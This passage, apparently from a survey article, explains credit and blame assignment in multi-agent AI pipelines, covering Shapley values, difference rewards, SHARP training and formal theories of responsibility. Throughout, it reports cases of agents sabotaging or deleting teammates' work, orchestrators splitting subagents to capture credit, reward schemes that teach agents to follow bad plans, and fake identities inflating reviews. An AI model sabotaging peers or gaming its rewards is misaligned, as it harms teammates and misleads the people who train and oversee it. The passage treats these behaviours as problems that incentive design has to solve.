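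The figures for Base matter most for the system as a whole. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found that Base had about 79% of all review records but only 10.5% of registered identities.

One top rating was enough to lift the median agent's score above 90 out of 100. Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median Ethereum agent's score by 11 points but lowered the median BNB Smart Chain agent's by 9. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each person or organisation, instead of each account, and extending the ban on self-review to accounts with the same source of funds.

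*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits the damage without identifying who is behind each account. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if there is enough unused trust along a path from buyer to seller. If honest agents have extended a total of 10 in trust to each of two dishonest ones, honest buyers can lose at most 20, however many more identities the dishonest agents create and however much those identities trust one another.

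A payment reserves trust along its path. A good review releases that trust and adds a direct link from buyer to seller, while a bad review uses it up. In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, possible losses stayed within the limit. The system depends on a few honest agents to provide the initial trust, and a patient attacker could raise the limit by first doing honest work. The system also doesn't prevent A from splitting to earn 25, because it controls how much buyers risk and doesn't affect how the 90 is divided.

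### Attacks within and between firms

Splitting and merging are worthwhile only when someone collects the combined share. Inside one firm, the developer normally decides which agents count as contributors, and a subagent can't open a second account. But an orchestrator that creates its own subagents can have an incentive to split or merge them if it also receives credit for their shares. The developer can remove that incentive by treating the orchestrator and everything it creates as one contributor.

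Agents inside a firm can also copy or sabotage each other's work, because they only need access to it. In Anthropic's experiment with three agents rewriting one program, the sabotage began with no credit shares at stake. Separate workspaces and limits on who can change shared files would protect against this even if the credit rule doesn't.

Outside vendors can use false names, merge, or secretly agree on what to report. A contract can require them to disclose related companies and can fix the list of paid contributors before the work starts. Their agents may have less opportunity for sabotage if each runs on its vendor's own systems, but shared files would give them the same access as in-house agents have.

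Common ownership can remove a firm's incentive for sabotage without removing the agent's. A firm that owned O and A would lose 10 if A disabled B, because its total would fall from 70 to 60. But if the firm trained A to maximise A's own Shapley share, A would still gain 10.

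## Credit as a reward in training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behavior in higher-reward attempts more likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method for language models, compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. When several agents share the work, the developer has to choose which reward each receives.

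### One reward for the whole team

The simplest choice is to reward every agent with the score of the finished product. Suppose in the running example O always does its part, while A and B each work in half the runs. The table compares this shared reward with A's difference reward, which is the amount the team's score would fall without A.

| Run | Shared reward | Compared with average | A's difference reward | Compared with average |
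|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 90 | +37.5 | 30 | +7.5 |
| Only A works | 60 | +7.5 | 60 | +37.5 |
| Only B works | 60 | +7.5 | 0 | −22.5 |
| Neither works | 0 | −52.5 | 0 | −22.5 |

When only B works, the shared reward is above average, so training makes A more likely to idle. When neither worker does anything, O's reward is 52.5 below average, so training makes O less likely to repeat its plan, even if the plan was good.

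These errors cancel over many runs. A's shared reward is 45 higher on average when it works than when it idles, so A should eventually learn to work. The difference reward has the same average gap, but it never gives A an above-average reward for idling. The shared reward's main weakness is therefore noise, which tends to get worse as the team grows because each agent's reward depends on more of what others did.

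A team may stop improving before the noise averages out. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent learns something useful and a second stops exploring because its experiments would disrupt the first. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) studies lazy agents in teams of language models. It attributes part of the problem to a version of GRPO that divides by the number of turns in a run, which gives each turn more weight in short runs. Removing that division reduced the laziness but didn't eliminate it.

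### Difference rewards and COMA

Let *G* be the team's score, *a*ᵢ the action of agent *i*, and *a*₋ᵢ the actions of everyone else. Wolpert and Tumer's difference reward is

*D*ᵢ = *G*(*a*₋ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) − *G*(*a*₋ᵢ, *c*ᵢ),

where *c*ᵢ is a fixed default action, such as doing nothing. Agent *i* can't affect the second term, so changing its action changes its own reward by exactly as much as the team's score.

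COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, compares an action with the agent's own average behaviour instead of a fixed default:

COMAᵢ = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − Σ πᵢ(*a*ᵢ′) × *Q*(*s*, (*a*₋ᵢ, *a*ᵢ′))

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is a central network's estimate of the team's score after the agents take actions *a* in situation *s*. The sum covers every action *a*ᵢ′ that agent *i* could have taken, weighted by the agent's probability πᵢ(*a*ᵢ′) of taking it. If B works, the team scores 90 when A works and 60 when A idles. The average is 75, so A gets +15 for working and −15 for idling. If B idles, A gets +30 for working and −30 for idling.

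The sum is easy to calculate in a game with a few possible moves, but an agent's message can be almost any text. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that developers can sample alternative messages but can't list them all. Many methods delete the agent instead, which measures the value of its presence as well as the value of what it wrote. In the example, deletion gives A 0 for idling, whatever B does. It gives A 30 for working when B works and 60 when B idles. The gaps between working and idling are the same as under COMA, but both of A's rewards are 15 higher when B works and 30 higher when B idles. These increases don't affect comparisons between two messages that A could send at the same point, but they can distort comparisons between different points or agents.

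### How SHARP trains a planner and its workers

*Who Deserves the Reward?* applies these ideas to language models. In its method, SHARP, a single model plays both a planner and the workers it calls, with a different prompt for each role. Training has six steps:

1. The model attempts each question eight times. In each run, the planner assigns subtasks to workers, which use tools such as web search.
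2. Every agent in a run receives 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The method hides one worker's output and checks how the answer changes. The worker's marginal credit is 1 if the correct answer depended on it, −1 if it spoiled a correct answer, and 0 otherwise.
4. The planner's marginal credit is the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero, multiplied by a constant λ.
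5. Each agent also receives a reward for making valid tool calls.
6. The method adds the three rewards with weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. It then subtracts the agent's own average across the runs and divides by its standard deviation.

In one example, the planner had to say what percentage of the world's Jews in 1931 belonged to the largest group. It correctly answered 92% after a worker searched for the figure. Without the worker's report, it guessed 85%, so the worker's credit was 1.

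Calculating a separate average for each agent prevents differences in role from looking like differences in performance. If the agents in the running example received their leave-one-out contributions of 90, 30 and 30 as rewards, the common average would be 50. Against that average, O would nearly always look good and the workers bad, whatever they did. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes another method, Dr. MAS, that uses separate averages to prevent unstable training.

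The paper describes its marginal credit as an approximation of the Shapley value, but it hides one worker at a time, which is the leave-one-out method. This method could discourage the planner from using backups. Suppose a question needs one successful worker, and each worker independently fails one time in ten. Calling two workers raises accuracy from 90% to 99%. But when both succeed, neither is necessary, so the planner gets no marginal credit. Its average marginal credit falls from 0.9λ to 0.09λ, which outweighs the gain in accuracy if λ is above about 0.11.

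### What SHARP's results show

The developers trained Qwen3-8B on questions from MuSiQue, which require combining several facts, and tested it on four sets of questions. SHARP's average score was 32.56, which was 23.66% higher than the average of two single-agent baselines and 14.05% higher than the average of four multi-agent ones. Each baseline average includes an untrained system, so these gains don't come from credit assignment alone.

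The most useful comparison is with MATPO, which trains a planner and workers on a shared reward. MATPO scored 30.81, and SHARP scored 1.75 points higher. More than half of this lead came from MuSiQue, one of the four sets, where SHARP scored 50.76 and MATPO scored 47.00. On FRAMES, another of the sets, their scores differed by only 0.19 points.

A further test on MuSiQue varied who received marginal credit:

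| Who received marginal credit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 47.00% |
| Planner only | 47.60% |
| Workers only | 48.00% |
| Planner and workers | 50.76% |

This is the best evidence that the marginal credit helped, and it suggests that the planner and workers learn better when both receive it. But the test set had only 200 questions, so the full gain is seven or eight questions. Calculating the credit also nearly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. The trained system used about 9% fewer tokens per question.

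Harmful subagents, those with negative marginal credit, fell from 5.48% to 4.40% of the total, and useful ones rose from 11.03% to 12.96%. Hiding any one of the remaining subagents made no difference to the result, although some may have duplicated useful ones. SHARP measured harm with the same test it used as a training reward, so the improvement in accuracy is stronger evidence than these percentages that the agents worked better together.

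### Rewarding only the agent that acts

Separate rewards can be much worse than a shared one if they go to the wrong agent. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) trained two agents to play Overcooked, a cooking game. In one kitchen, a counter separates the agents, so one has to pass ingredients to the other, who cooks. The agents learned nothing when only finished soups earned a reward, because they almost never completed one by chance. Urgun and Gungor therefore added rewards for intermediate steps, such as putting an ingredient in the pot.

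The chefs earned an average of 65.6 points from finished soups when they shared the intermediate rewards equally. The average fell to 0.4 when the same total reward for each step went only to the chef who performed it. This drop occurred in all five training runs.

Urgun and Gungor repeated the test with a reward program written by a language model. The program gave the cook 4.5 and the supplier 1.5 each time the cook put an ingredient in the pot. Giving all 6 to the cook reduced the number of ingredients placed from 13.8 to 2.1 per game, and the score again fell to 0.4. The supplier still received half the reward for every finished soup, but it got no immediate reward for passing the ingredients needed to make one.

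A Shapley division of the reward of 6 would give each chef 3, because both are necessary. The supplier learned to help when it received only half that amount, so receiving some credit seems to have mattered more than the exact share. These agents were small neural networks, not language models, and the result applies only when training keeps each agent's reward separate. A pipeline could have the same problem if training rewarded the agent that submitted a software fix but not the one that found the bug.

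### When the whole team fails

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* proposes different training methods for successful and failed runs. It is a theoretical paper with no experiments. After a success, each agent receives its Shapley value φᵢ, which the method then divides among the agent's *k* messages:

message reward = φᵢ × [1/*k* + λ(*s* − *s̄*)]

A judge model labels each message *s* = 1 if it advanced the agent's overall contribution, 0 if it was neutral, and −1 if it worked against that contribution. *s̄* is the agent's average label, and λ now controls how much the labels matter, up to a maximum of ½. If A has a Shapley value of 20 and sent one useful and one neutral message, then with λ = 0.25 the useful message gets 12.5 and the neutral one 7.5. If an agent's Shapley value is negative, the messages that contributed most to the harm receive the largest penalties.

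The paper argues that Shapley values offer little guidance after a failure because the shares must add up to zero. This is true if no smaller team could have succeeded, because every share is then zero. But suppose O and A could produce a report worth 60 on their own, and B's misleading findings make it worthless. If every other team also produces nothing, the Shapley values are 10 for O, 10 for A and −20 for B, which correctly identifies B as the problem.

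The proposed alternative is to find the first harmful message. A judge checks whether the run was still on track halfway through, then repeats this within the half that contains the error, so a run of 64 messages needs about six checks. The developer pairs the harmful message with a better one and trains the model to prefer the better one. The judge also assesses later messages separately, so agents that tried to repair the damage aren't penalised for the original error. However, searching by halves is reliable only if a run that goes wrong stays wrong. If the agents fix one error and later make another, the search could find either.

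### Negotiating the rewards

Agents can also respond to rewards without training. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) prompts language models to negotiate payments with one another. In its simplest test, Escape Room, one agent must spend 1 to pull a lever so that the other can leave and earn 10. A self-interested agent has no reason to pull the lever unless it is paid. If the agent that escapes pays the other 5.5, each ends up with 4.5.

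Before acting, each agent considers whether its plan would help or harm the others and proposes a payment. Afterwards, it estimates its contribution and negotiates a final division of the reward. Without negotiation, the agents consistently failed to escape. Ordinary negotiation sometimes worked. Prompting the agents to consider their effects on others produced cooperation, but often with an unfair split. When the agents also estimated their contributions and negotiated again afterwards, the payments were close to equal.

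The formula for that final step calculates each agent's leave-one-out contribution, not its Shapley value, because it uses the agent's marginal contribution to the full team for every coalition. If neither agent in Escape Room can earn anything alone, the formula would credit each with the full 9, so they would still have to negotiate a split.

In a second game, four heroes had to defeat a monster, and attacking it earned more than protecting or healing teammates. Hua and colleagues found that agents using Shapley-Coop shared the work of protecting the team and performed better than agents using ordinary negotiation. The researchers also used the method to divide rewards among the roles in a simulated software company, and compared the shares with ranges based on code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. On one of two projects, the chief technology officer and the programmer each received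 25%, although the officer's range was 5 to 11.7% and the programmer's started at 30.9%. The experiments therefore support using the method to encourage cooperation more strongly than using it to measure contributions in realistic work.

### Training the orchestrator

Companies have published little about how they train orchestrators. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) identifies Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the only industrial system it examined whose developer explicitly describes training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. Moonshot reports that the orchestrator can manage up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps. Part of its training signal, called Critical Steps, penalises an orchestrator that appears to run work in parallel without making real progress. Moonshot can therefore assess how well the orchestrator divides the work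 without having to allocate credit among up to 100 subagents.

A developer can simplify credit assignment by freezing the subagents and training only the orchestrator, which can then receive the team's full score. The score would still be noisy, because a good plan can fail when a subagent misreads a document. The subagents also wouldn't learn to write reports that are easier for the orchestrator to use.

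M-GRPO, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, trains the main agent and its subagents separately. It estimates each agent's contribution by comparing different teams, then uses ordinary GRPO to train each agent on its own actions. Other methods rely on a language model's judgement. In MAPPA, the model scores every action; in LLM-MCA, it reads the conversation and assesses each agent; and in QLLM, it writes a program that calculates the credit.

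A transcript may not contain enough information to judge an action's credit. Suppose an agent uses one tool when a hidden server is working and another when it isn't, and every run succeeds. No one can tell from the transcript whether switching tools would have helped or hurt. Zhang proves that, without further assumptions, text records can leave even the sign of an action's credit unknown. A developer can avoid this problem by restoring the exact state from before the action and trying an alternative.

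### Whether the axioms matter for learning

The axioms that make the Shapley value attractive for dividing payment seem less important in training. Full allocation does not affect what SHARP's agents learn, because the method subtracts each agent's average reward. It matters more that an agent's reward rises when its action helps the team.

Difference rewards have this property, but Shapley rewards may not. Suppose A and B are perfect substitutes and B is already working. A's work would add nothing, but it would raise A's Shapley value from 0 to 15, so training would encourage the duplication. A's difference reward would stay at 0 if it worked alongside B, but would rise to 90 if B stopped and A worked instead. A reward of zero can therefore correctly indicate in training that extra work isn't needed, although Jiang and colleagues criticise leave-one-out for giving duplicated agents zero.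 Shapley rewards can also encourage sabotage, as when A gained by deleting B's index.

*Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compared difference rewards with Shapley-based rewards for choosing which past experiences agents should reuse. With difference rewards, the correct answer ranked first or in the top three more often, but results for the top ten were similar. The paper suggests that averaging over coalitions diluted the credit for decisive actions and favoured generic habits, such as combining other agents' comments. Its Shapley estimates sampled a limited number of orders in which agents could join, so sampling noise may explain some of the disadvantage. The experiment didn't retrain the underlying models.

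*A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by sharing half the reward equally and dividing the other half by Shapley value. In the running example, O would get 40 and each worker 25. This method violates the null player axiom, because an agent that contributes nothing still receives part of the equally shared half. But it did better on three simulated robot tasks than versions that used only a shared reward or only Shapley values.

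Ding and colleagues claim that their division always lies in the core of a convex game, but it doesn't. If one agent earns 90 alone and a second adds nothing, the method gives the first 67.5 and the second 22.5, so the first would be better off leaving. The error doesn't affect the robot results, since the agents couldn't leave.

Another reason to use simpler signals is that they require less computation. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) considers Shapley values too computationally demanding for many teams that generate long texts. Its method compares each agent with a baseline suited to its role, often without generating any extra text. Overall, the limited evidence favours a marginal signal that takes little computation over exact Shapley values. Zhang warns that results from different papers aren't directly comparable, and found that only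 9 of 27 papers on agents reported repeated training runs.

Agents trained on a good marginal signal can still learn bad behaviour if the team's score is poorly designed. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai et al., 2026) considers agents that each add claims to a shared list. If the score is the fraction of all true findings that the team reports, adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim has any chance of being true, so agents trained on that score would learn to report every guess. If a false claim lowers the score by as much as a true one raises it, reporting a claim raises the expected score only when the claim is more than 50% likely to be true.

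## How blame differs from credit

Credit compares a pipeline's result with what smaller teams would have produced, while blame usually compares it with the best result the same team could have achieved. If B does nothing in the running example, the report is worth 60 instead of 90, and the Shapley credit is 30 for O, 30 for A and 0 for B. A blameless agent can also get zero, so B's zero doesn't show that it did anything wrong. To blame B, someone has to know that it could have supplied the missing 30.

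### Blame as a share of the shortfall

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, define blame as a share of this shortfall. For any group of agents *S*, the shortfall is

Δ(*S*) = (the best result *S* could bring about if all the others behaved as they did) − (the actual result)

Δ(*S*) replaces the value function *v*(*S*), so an operator can apply any allocation rule to it. The Shapley value then averages over the orders in which the agents could switch from what they did to the best they could have done.

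If A and B both idle while O does its part, the report is worth nothing and everyone's credit is zero, but the shortfall is 90. Either worker alone could have raised the result by 60, and the two together by 90. O was already doing its part, so it couldn't have raised the result. The Shapley blame is therefore 45 for each worker and 0 for O. The calculation never removes an agent from the pipeline, so O can't receive a large share of the blame just because the software crashes without it.

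The best possible result is hard to know. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume a complete model of the task, which is realistic for a small game but not for a research report. An operator would probably have to use the best of many recorded runs instead. Who can be at fault also depends on which options each agent is assumed to have. If A runs on a model too weak to read the filings, A bears no blame for misreading them as long as its only options are that model's outputs. O bears some blame if it could have picked a better model.

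### Better conduct and missing evidence

Besides versions of the Shapley axioms, the paper proposes two requirements of its own:

- Performance monotonicity: if an agent changes its behaviour, the others don't, and the result is at least as good as before, the agent's blame must not rise.
- Blackstone consistency: an agent must not receive more blame just because the evidence about how the agents behaved is incomplete. The name refers to the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer.

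The Shapley value can violate performance monotonicity. Suppose O writes a plan, and A either follows it or falls back on a simple method of its own. The result depends on both choices:

| | A follows the plan | A falls back |
|---|---|---|
| O plans well | 10 | 1 |
| O plans badly | 0 | 1 |

Suppose O plans badly. If A follows the plan, the result is 0 and the shortfall is 10. O alone could have gained 10 by planning well, and A alone could have gained 1 by falling back. A adds 1 if it improves before O does and nothing if it improves after. Averaging over the two orders gives A a Shapley blame of 0.5 and O a Shapley blame of 9.5.

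If A falls back instead, the result rises to 1 and the shortfall drops to 9. Neither agent could now improve the result alone. A better plan from the other agent would not help because A would ignore it, and A would do worse by following the bad plan. They could gain 9 only by changing together, so each gets 4.5 of the blame. A's blame is nine times as high as before, even though A improved the result. A developer who used this blame as a penalty in training would teach A to follow bad plans.

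A defender of the Shapley value could reply that A deserves the extra blame because its fallback would have wasted a good plan too. That is fair if A falls back whatever O sends. But if A falls back only when the plan is bad, O alone could have gained 9, and the Shapley value assigns all 9 to O and nothing to A. In both cases, the log would show a bad plan, a fallback and a result of 1. To assign blame correctly, the operator also has to find out what A would have done with a good plan.

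The same example shows how to satisfy Blackstone consistency. Suppose the operator knows that O planned badly but has lost the records of A's choice and of the result. If the operator assumes the better result, the total blame is 9, which can't exceed the true shortfall. But A's half of that total would be far too much if A had followed the plan. It is safer to give each agent the lowest blame that fits the evidence, which is 0.5 for A and 4.5 for O.

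At least 4 of the shortfall then goes unassigned. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that blaming agents too little can encourage bad behaviour. It could also encourage poor record-keeping, since losing the log cuts O's blame from 9.5 to 4.5 if A followed the plan.

### Why no rule meets every requirement

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that performance monotonicity conflicts with three familiar axioms taken together: full allocation, symmetry, and zero blame for agents who could not have improved any group's result. The proof uses two agents that each choose 0, 1 or 2. The result is 0 if both choose 0. It is 2 if at least one chooses 2 and neither chooses 1. Otherwise, it is 0.9.

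Suppose first that both agents choose 0. Either could have raised the result to 2 by choosing 2, so they are symmetric and each must bear half of the shortfall, which is 1.

Suppose the first agent chooses 1 and the second still chooses 0. The result is 0.9. The second agent can't improve this result alone and adds nothing to what the first could achieve, so it must bear no blame. The first must bear the whole shortfall of 1.1. The first agent's choice has improved the result from 0 to 0.9 but raised its blame from 1 to 1.1.

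A rule can avoid this contradiction by giving up one of the axioms. Dividing the shortfall equally satisfies performance monotonicity, because a better result leaves less blame for everyone, but it also blames agents who did nothing wrong. Another rule blames each agent for the amount it alone could have gained. In the fallback example, this rule gives A a blame of 1 if it follows the bad plan and 0 if it falls back. But the total blame no longer matches the shortfall. If A follows the plan, the blame adds up to 11 for a shortfall of 10, and if A falls back, no agent is blamed for the shortfall of 9.

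### Average participation

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called average participation. An agent is pivotal if improving its conduct would raise the best result of at least one group. The rule divides each group's shortfall equally among its pivotal members, then averages over all 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty groups. Agents that aren't pivotal get no blame.

In the fallback example there are three groups: A, O and the pair. If A follows the bad plan, its blame is (1 + 5)/3 = 2 and O's is (10 + 5)/3 = 5. If A falls back, each gets 4.5/3 = 1.5. A's blame now drops when A improves the result, but the rule assigns only 7 of the 10 lost in the first case and 3 of the 9 lost in the second.

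The rule never assigns more blame than the shortfall, but it guarantees performance monotonicity only when the same agents are pivotal before and after the change. For example, if the middling result in the impossibility proof were 0.1 instead of 0.9, the first agent would improve the result from 0 to 0.1, but its blame would rise from 1 to about 1.27 because the second agent would no longer be pivotal.

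Average participation also depends on the number of blameless agents. When A and B both idle, each gets 30 if O counts as one of the agents but 35 if it doesn't, even though O gets zero either way. Adding more blameless agents would lower each worker's blame towards 26.25, while the Shapley blame would stay at 45. Under average participation, a vendor facing a penalty would therefore gain by adding agents that do nothing to the pipeline.

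### Tests in two small games

The paper tests these rules in two simulated games. In the first, one agent moves across a grid and a second can override its moves for a small penalty. The second agent planned its overrides using a model of the first, and the experimenters varied the model's accuracy. An accurate model gives the best result, so a rule with performance monotonicity should blame the second agent least when its model is correct. Average participation met this requirement, as did the rule that blames each agent for what it alone could have gained. The Shapley and Banzhaf values didn't, so under those rules the second agent could have reduced its blame by planning with an inaccurate model of the first.

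The second game tests how the rules behave when agents must change together. Four agents with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 repeatedly choose between two levels. The team gains a point when the total weight on the lower level reaches a threshold and loses a point otherwise. All four always choose the upper level. With thresholds of 1, 7, 9 and 10, at least one, two, three and four agents, respectively, would have to switch levels for the team to gain a point. The table shows the total blame for these settings as a percentage of the shortfall.

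| Fewest agents who must change | Shapley | Banzhaf | Each agent's gain alone | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 400% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 125% | 0% | 33% |
| 3 | 100% | 75% | 0% | 13% |
| 4 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 7% |

Average participation therefore assigns very little blame for coordination failures, which are common in pipelines whose agents depend on one another's work. The Shapley value is a better choice for an operator who wants to explain the whole failure, despite its perverse incentives.

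Triantafyllou and colleagues also tested blame assignment when the agents' behaviour was uncertain. Calculating Shapley blame from a single best estimate typically blamed an agent too much, and the error grew with the uncertainty. The Blackstone-consistent version never blamed an agent too much, but it assigned less blame in total as uncertainty increased. It also took about 92 seconds to compute for the four agents, versus about 2 for the ordinary calculation. Among the Blackstone-consistent rules, average participation stayed closest to the shares it would have assigned with full information.

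All these rules judge agents by results alone. The paper's own counterexample is a collision between two drivers, one of whom has run a stop sign. That driver could have done nothing else to prevent the collision, but the other could probably have avoided it by breaking the speed limit. A rule based on results puts more blame on the law-abiding driver. An operator can exclude forbidden actions when calculating the best result, but a violation that makes no difference to the outcome would still receive no blame.

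### Degrees of causal responsibility

The simplest way to test whether an agent's action caused a single event, such as a wrong revenue figure in one report, is to check whether the event would have happened without that action. This works for an election won by 6 votes to 5, where any of the six majority voters could have changed the outcome by voting the other way. But when the vote is 11 to 0, changing any one vote would leave the outcome the same, so by this test no vote was a cause.

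Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, solve this by counting how far each voter was from making a difference. An agent's degree of responsibility is

1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that agent. It is zero if the agent wasn't a cause. In the 6–5 vote *k* is 0, so each of the six has a degree of 1. In the 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. After a vote of 1,001 to 0, it would be 1/501.

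These degrees aren't shares of a fixed total, since they add up to 6 in the close election and 11/6 in the unanimous one. Shapley blame, calculated from which groups could have reversed the result, would be 1/6 each in the close election and 1/11 each in the unanimous one, for a total of 1 in both.

Timing can make responsibility harder to assign. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Chockler and Halpern give Billy a degree of responsibility of 0 and Suzy 1/2, because the outcome would depend on her if Billy hadn't thrown. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that Suzy's degree depends on which alternative situations the model allows. The same question arises if A and B send O the same wrong figure and O uses whichever copy arrives first.

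Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, disagree about Billy. They compare the case to two assassins who shoot the same person at the same time without knowing about each other. They would hold both assassins responsible, even though the laws of physics may determine whose bullet lands first. Similarly, in a pipeline, B's wrong figure is equally good evidence that B needs fixing whether or not A's message arrived first.

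Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it knew before it acted. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, only one rifle holds live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Sometimes what an agent should have known matters more than what it knew. A subagent that repeats a forged filing might deserve little blame if the forgery was undetectable, and much more if a routine check would have exposed it.

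Under this formula, an agent can also reduce its responsibility by making more mistakes. If A enters one wrong figure that ruins the report, that action has a degree of responsibility of 1. If A enters three, each bad enough to ruin the report alone, two would need correcting before the third made a difference, so each has a degree of 1/3. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) extends the measure to sequences of actions and prevents agents from reducing their responsibility in this way.

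Their 2022 paper also addresses agents that react to one another. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. Under a standard definition of cause, the bodyguard gets credit for saving a life, since the poison would have killed without the antidote. But the assassin would not have added the poison if the antidote hadn't been there. The paper's definition therefore depends on what each agent knew when it chose its action and how it would have acted in other circumstances. The fallback example requires the same information about A.

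Such cases aren't rare. Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated a card game with 12 actions per game, and in most games at least two actions violated their requirement under the standard definition. Correcting for this and a related problem changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by as much as 50 to 112% in total, depending on the method. Finding the causes requires checking many combinations of actions. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a tree search to reduce that work.

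### Groups that could have coordinated

Sometimes a group could easily have prevented an outcome that no member could have expected to change alone. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, give the example of 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least ten overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman correctly expects the fish to die whatever he does, so he overfishes. Although together they killed all the fish, each one's individual blameworthiness is close to zero.

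Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the group. A group's blameworthiness depends on how much it could have reduced the probability of the bad outcome and how costly it would have been to coordinate:

group blameworthiness = δ × (*N* − extra cost)/*N*

Here δ is the reduction in probability, and *N* sets how heavily cost counts. The formula uses whichever alternative gives the highest figure. Suppose a team of agents could have cut the risk of a serious error from 50% to 10% by cross-checking one another, at an extra cost of 20. With *N* = 100, the team's blameworthiness would be 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the operator had given the agents no way to communicate, the cost would be prohibitive and the team's blameworthiness close to zero.

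Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blame among its members by the Shapley value, relying on Young's axioms of full allocation, symmetry and monotonicity. Their example is a committee of seven whose members could have pressed one another to pass a bill. One member who voted no had a blameworthiness of 0.073. Another with the same beliefs, who could have changed her own vote at a quarter of the cost, had 0.120. A member who voted yes still had 0.022, because she could have helped persuade the others.

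A member's blame can rise even as the group's falls. In the paper, assuming that a member believed social pressure was less effective lowered the group's blameworthiness from 0.390 to 0.317 but raised hers from 0.073 to 0.079, because her own vote mattered more. Each figure is relative to one set of beliefs and costs. If every agent in a pipeline supplies its own beliefs and costs, the individual figures needn't add up to any single total.

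Dividing the group's blame doesn't fully solve the problem of the fishermen either. Even if the group has a blameworthiness of 1, the maximum, each of the 100 fishermen gets only 0.01 by symmetry. That is still close to zero, the result Friedenberg and Halpern found unsatisfactory when they judged the fishermen individually.

### Looking forward and looking back

The fishermen might have avoided the problem if someone had been in charge of preventing it. Baier and colleagues separate this forward-looking responsibility from the responsibility that an agent bears after an event. They define three kinds:

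- A group has forward responsibility if it could guarantee that the bad outcome never happens, whatever the others do, and no smaller group within it could.
- A group has strategic backward responsibility if, at some point in the actual run, it knew enough to guarantee a better outcome.
- A group has causal backward responsibility if different actions would have avoided the outcome given what the others did, whether or not the group could have known this.

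Both backward kinds of responsibility also apply only to the smallest groups that meet the condition. Suppose A and B each report revenue in dollars or euros without seeing the other's choice, and the report is wrong if they differ. If A picks dollars and B picks euros, each has causal responsibility because either could have matched the other. Neither has strategic responsibility alone, because neither knew what the other would pick. Together they could have agreed on a currency, so the pair has both strategic and forward responsibility.

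Baier and colleagues prove that a group has forward responsibility exactly when it contains a strategically responsible group for every possible run with the bad outcome, and no smaller group does. They assume that agents remember what they have seen and done, and that members of a group share what they know. Subagents with separate contexts may not share what they know unless their operator lets them communicate.

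The survey *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) associates forward notions of responsibility with designing a system and backward notions with inspecting it after a failure. An operator could use forward responsibility to check in advance that the pipeline has an agent able to prevent each serious error. For example, an orchestrator could prevent currency mix-ups by converting every figure into one currency. If an error still occurs, the operator can use backward responsibility to check whether that agent had the information it needed at the time.

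### Whether blame is a fixed sum

Shapley blame treats a failure as a fixed amount to be divided, so more blame for one agent means less for the others. Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman (1985), argue that an agent's responsibility doesn't shrink because others are responsible too. On this view, responsibility depends on what the agent did, what it knew and how its action led to the outcome.

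Two cases show where the accounts differ. In the first, A and B each make an error, and either error alone would ruin the report. In the second, each error is harmless by itself, but the two together ruin the report. In the table, the loss is 1.

| Account | Either error is enough | Both errors are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley blame | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Average participation | 1/6 each | 1/2 each |
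| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Zimmerman's view | Full responsibility for each | Full responsibility for each |

The first case is the better argument against a fixed sum. If A had made the only error, it would have been fully responsible. B's error doesn't make A's less serious, so it is hard to see why it should halve A's responsibility. Chockler and Halpern's measure also halves A's responsibility, even though its degrees don't add up to a fixed total.

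Philosophers who reject the fixed sum still disagree about the second case. Zimmerman would say that every action needs favourable conditions, and that B's error is just another condition that allowed A's error to do harm. The opposing view is that A is only partly responsible because it only partly caused the loss. This view doesn't require A and B to share a fixed amount of responsibility, because A's responsibility depends on how much its action contributed, whether or not another agent supplied the rest. A's responsibility would be just as partial if the second error came from a faulty disk, which nobody would blame.

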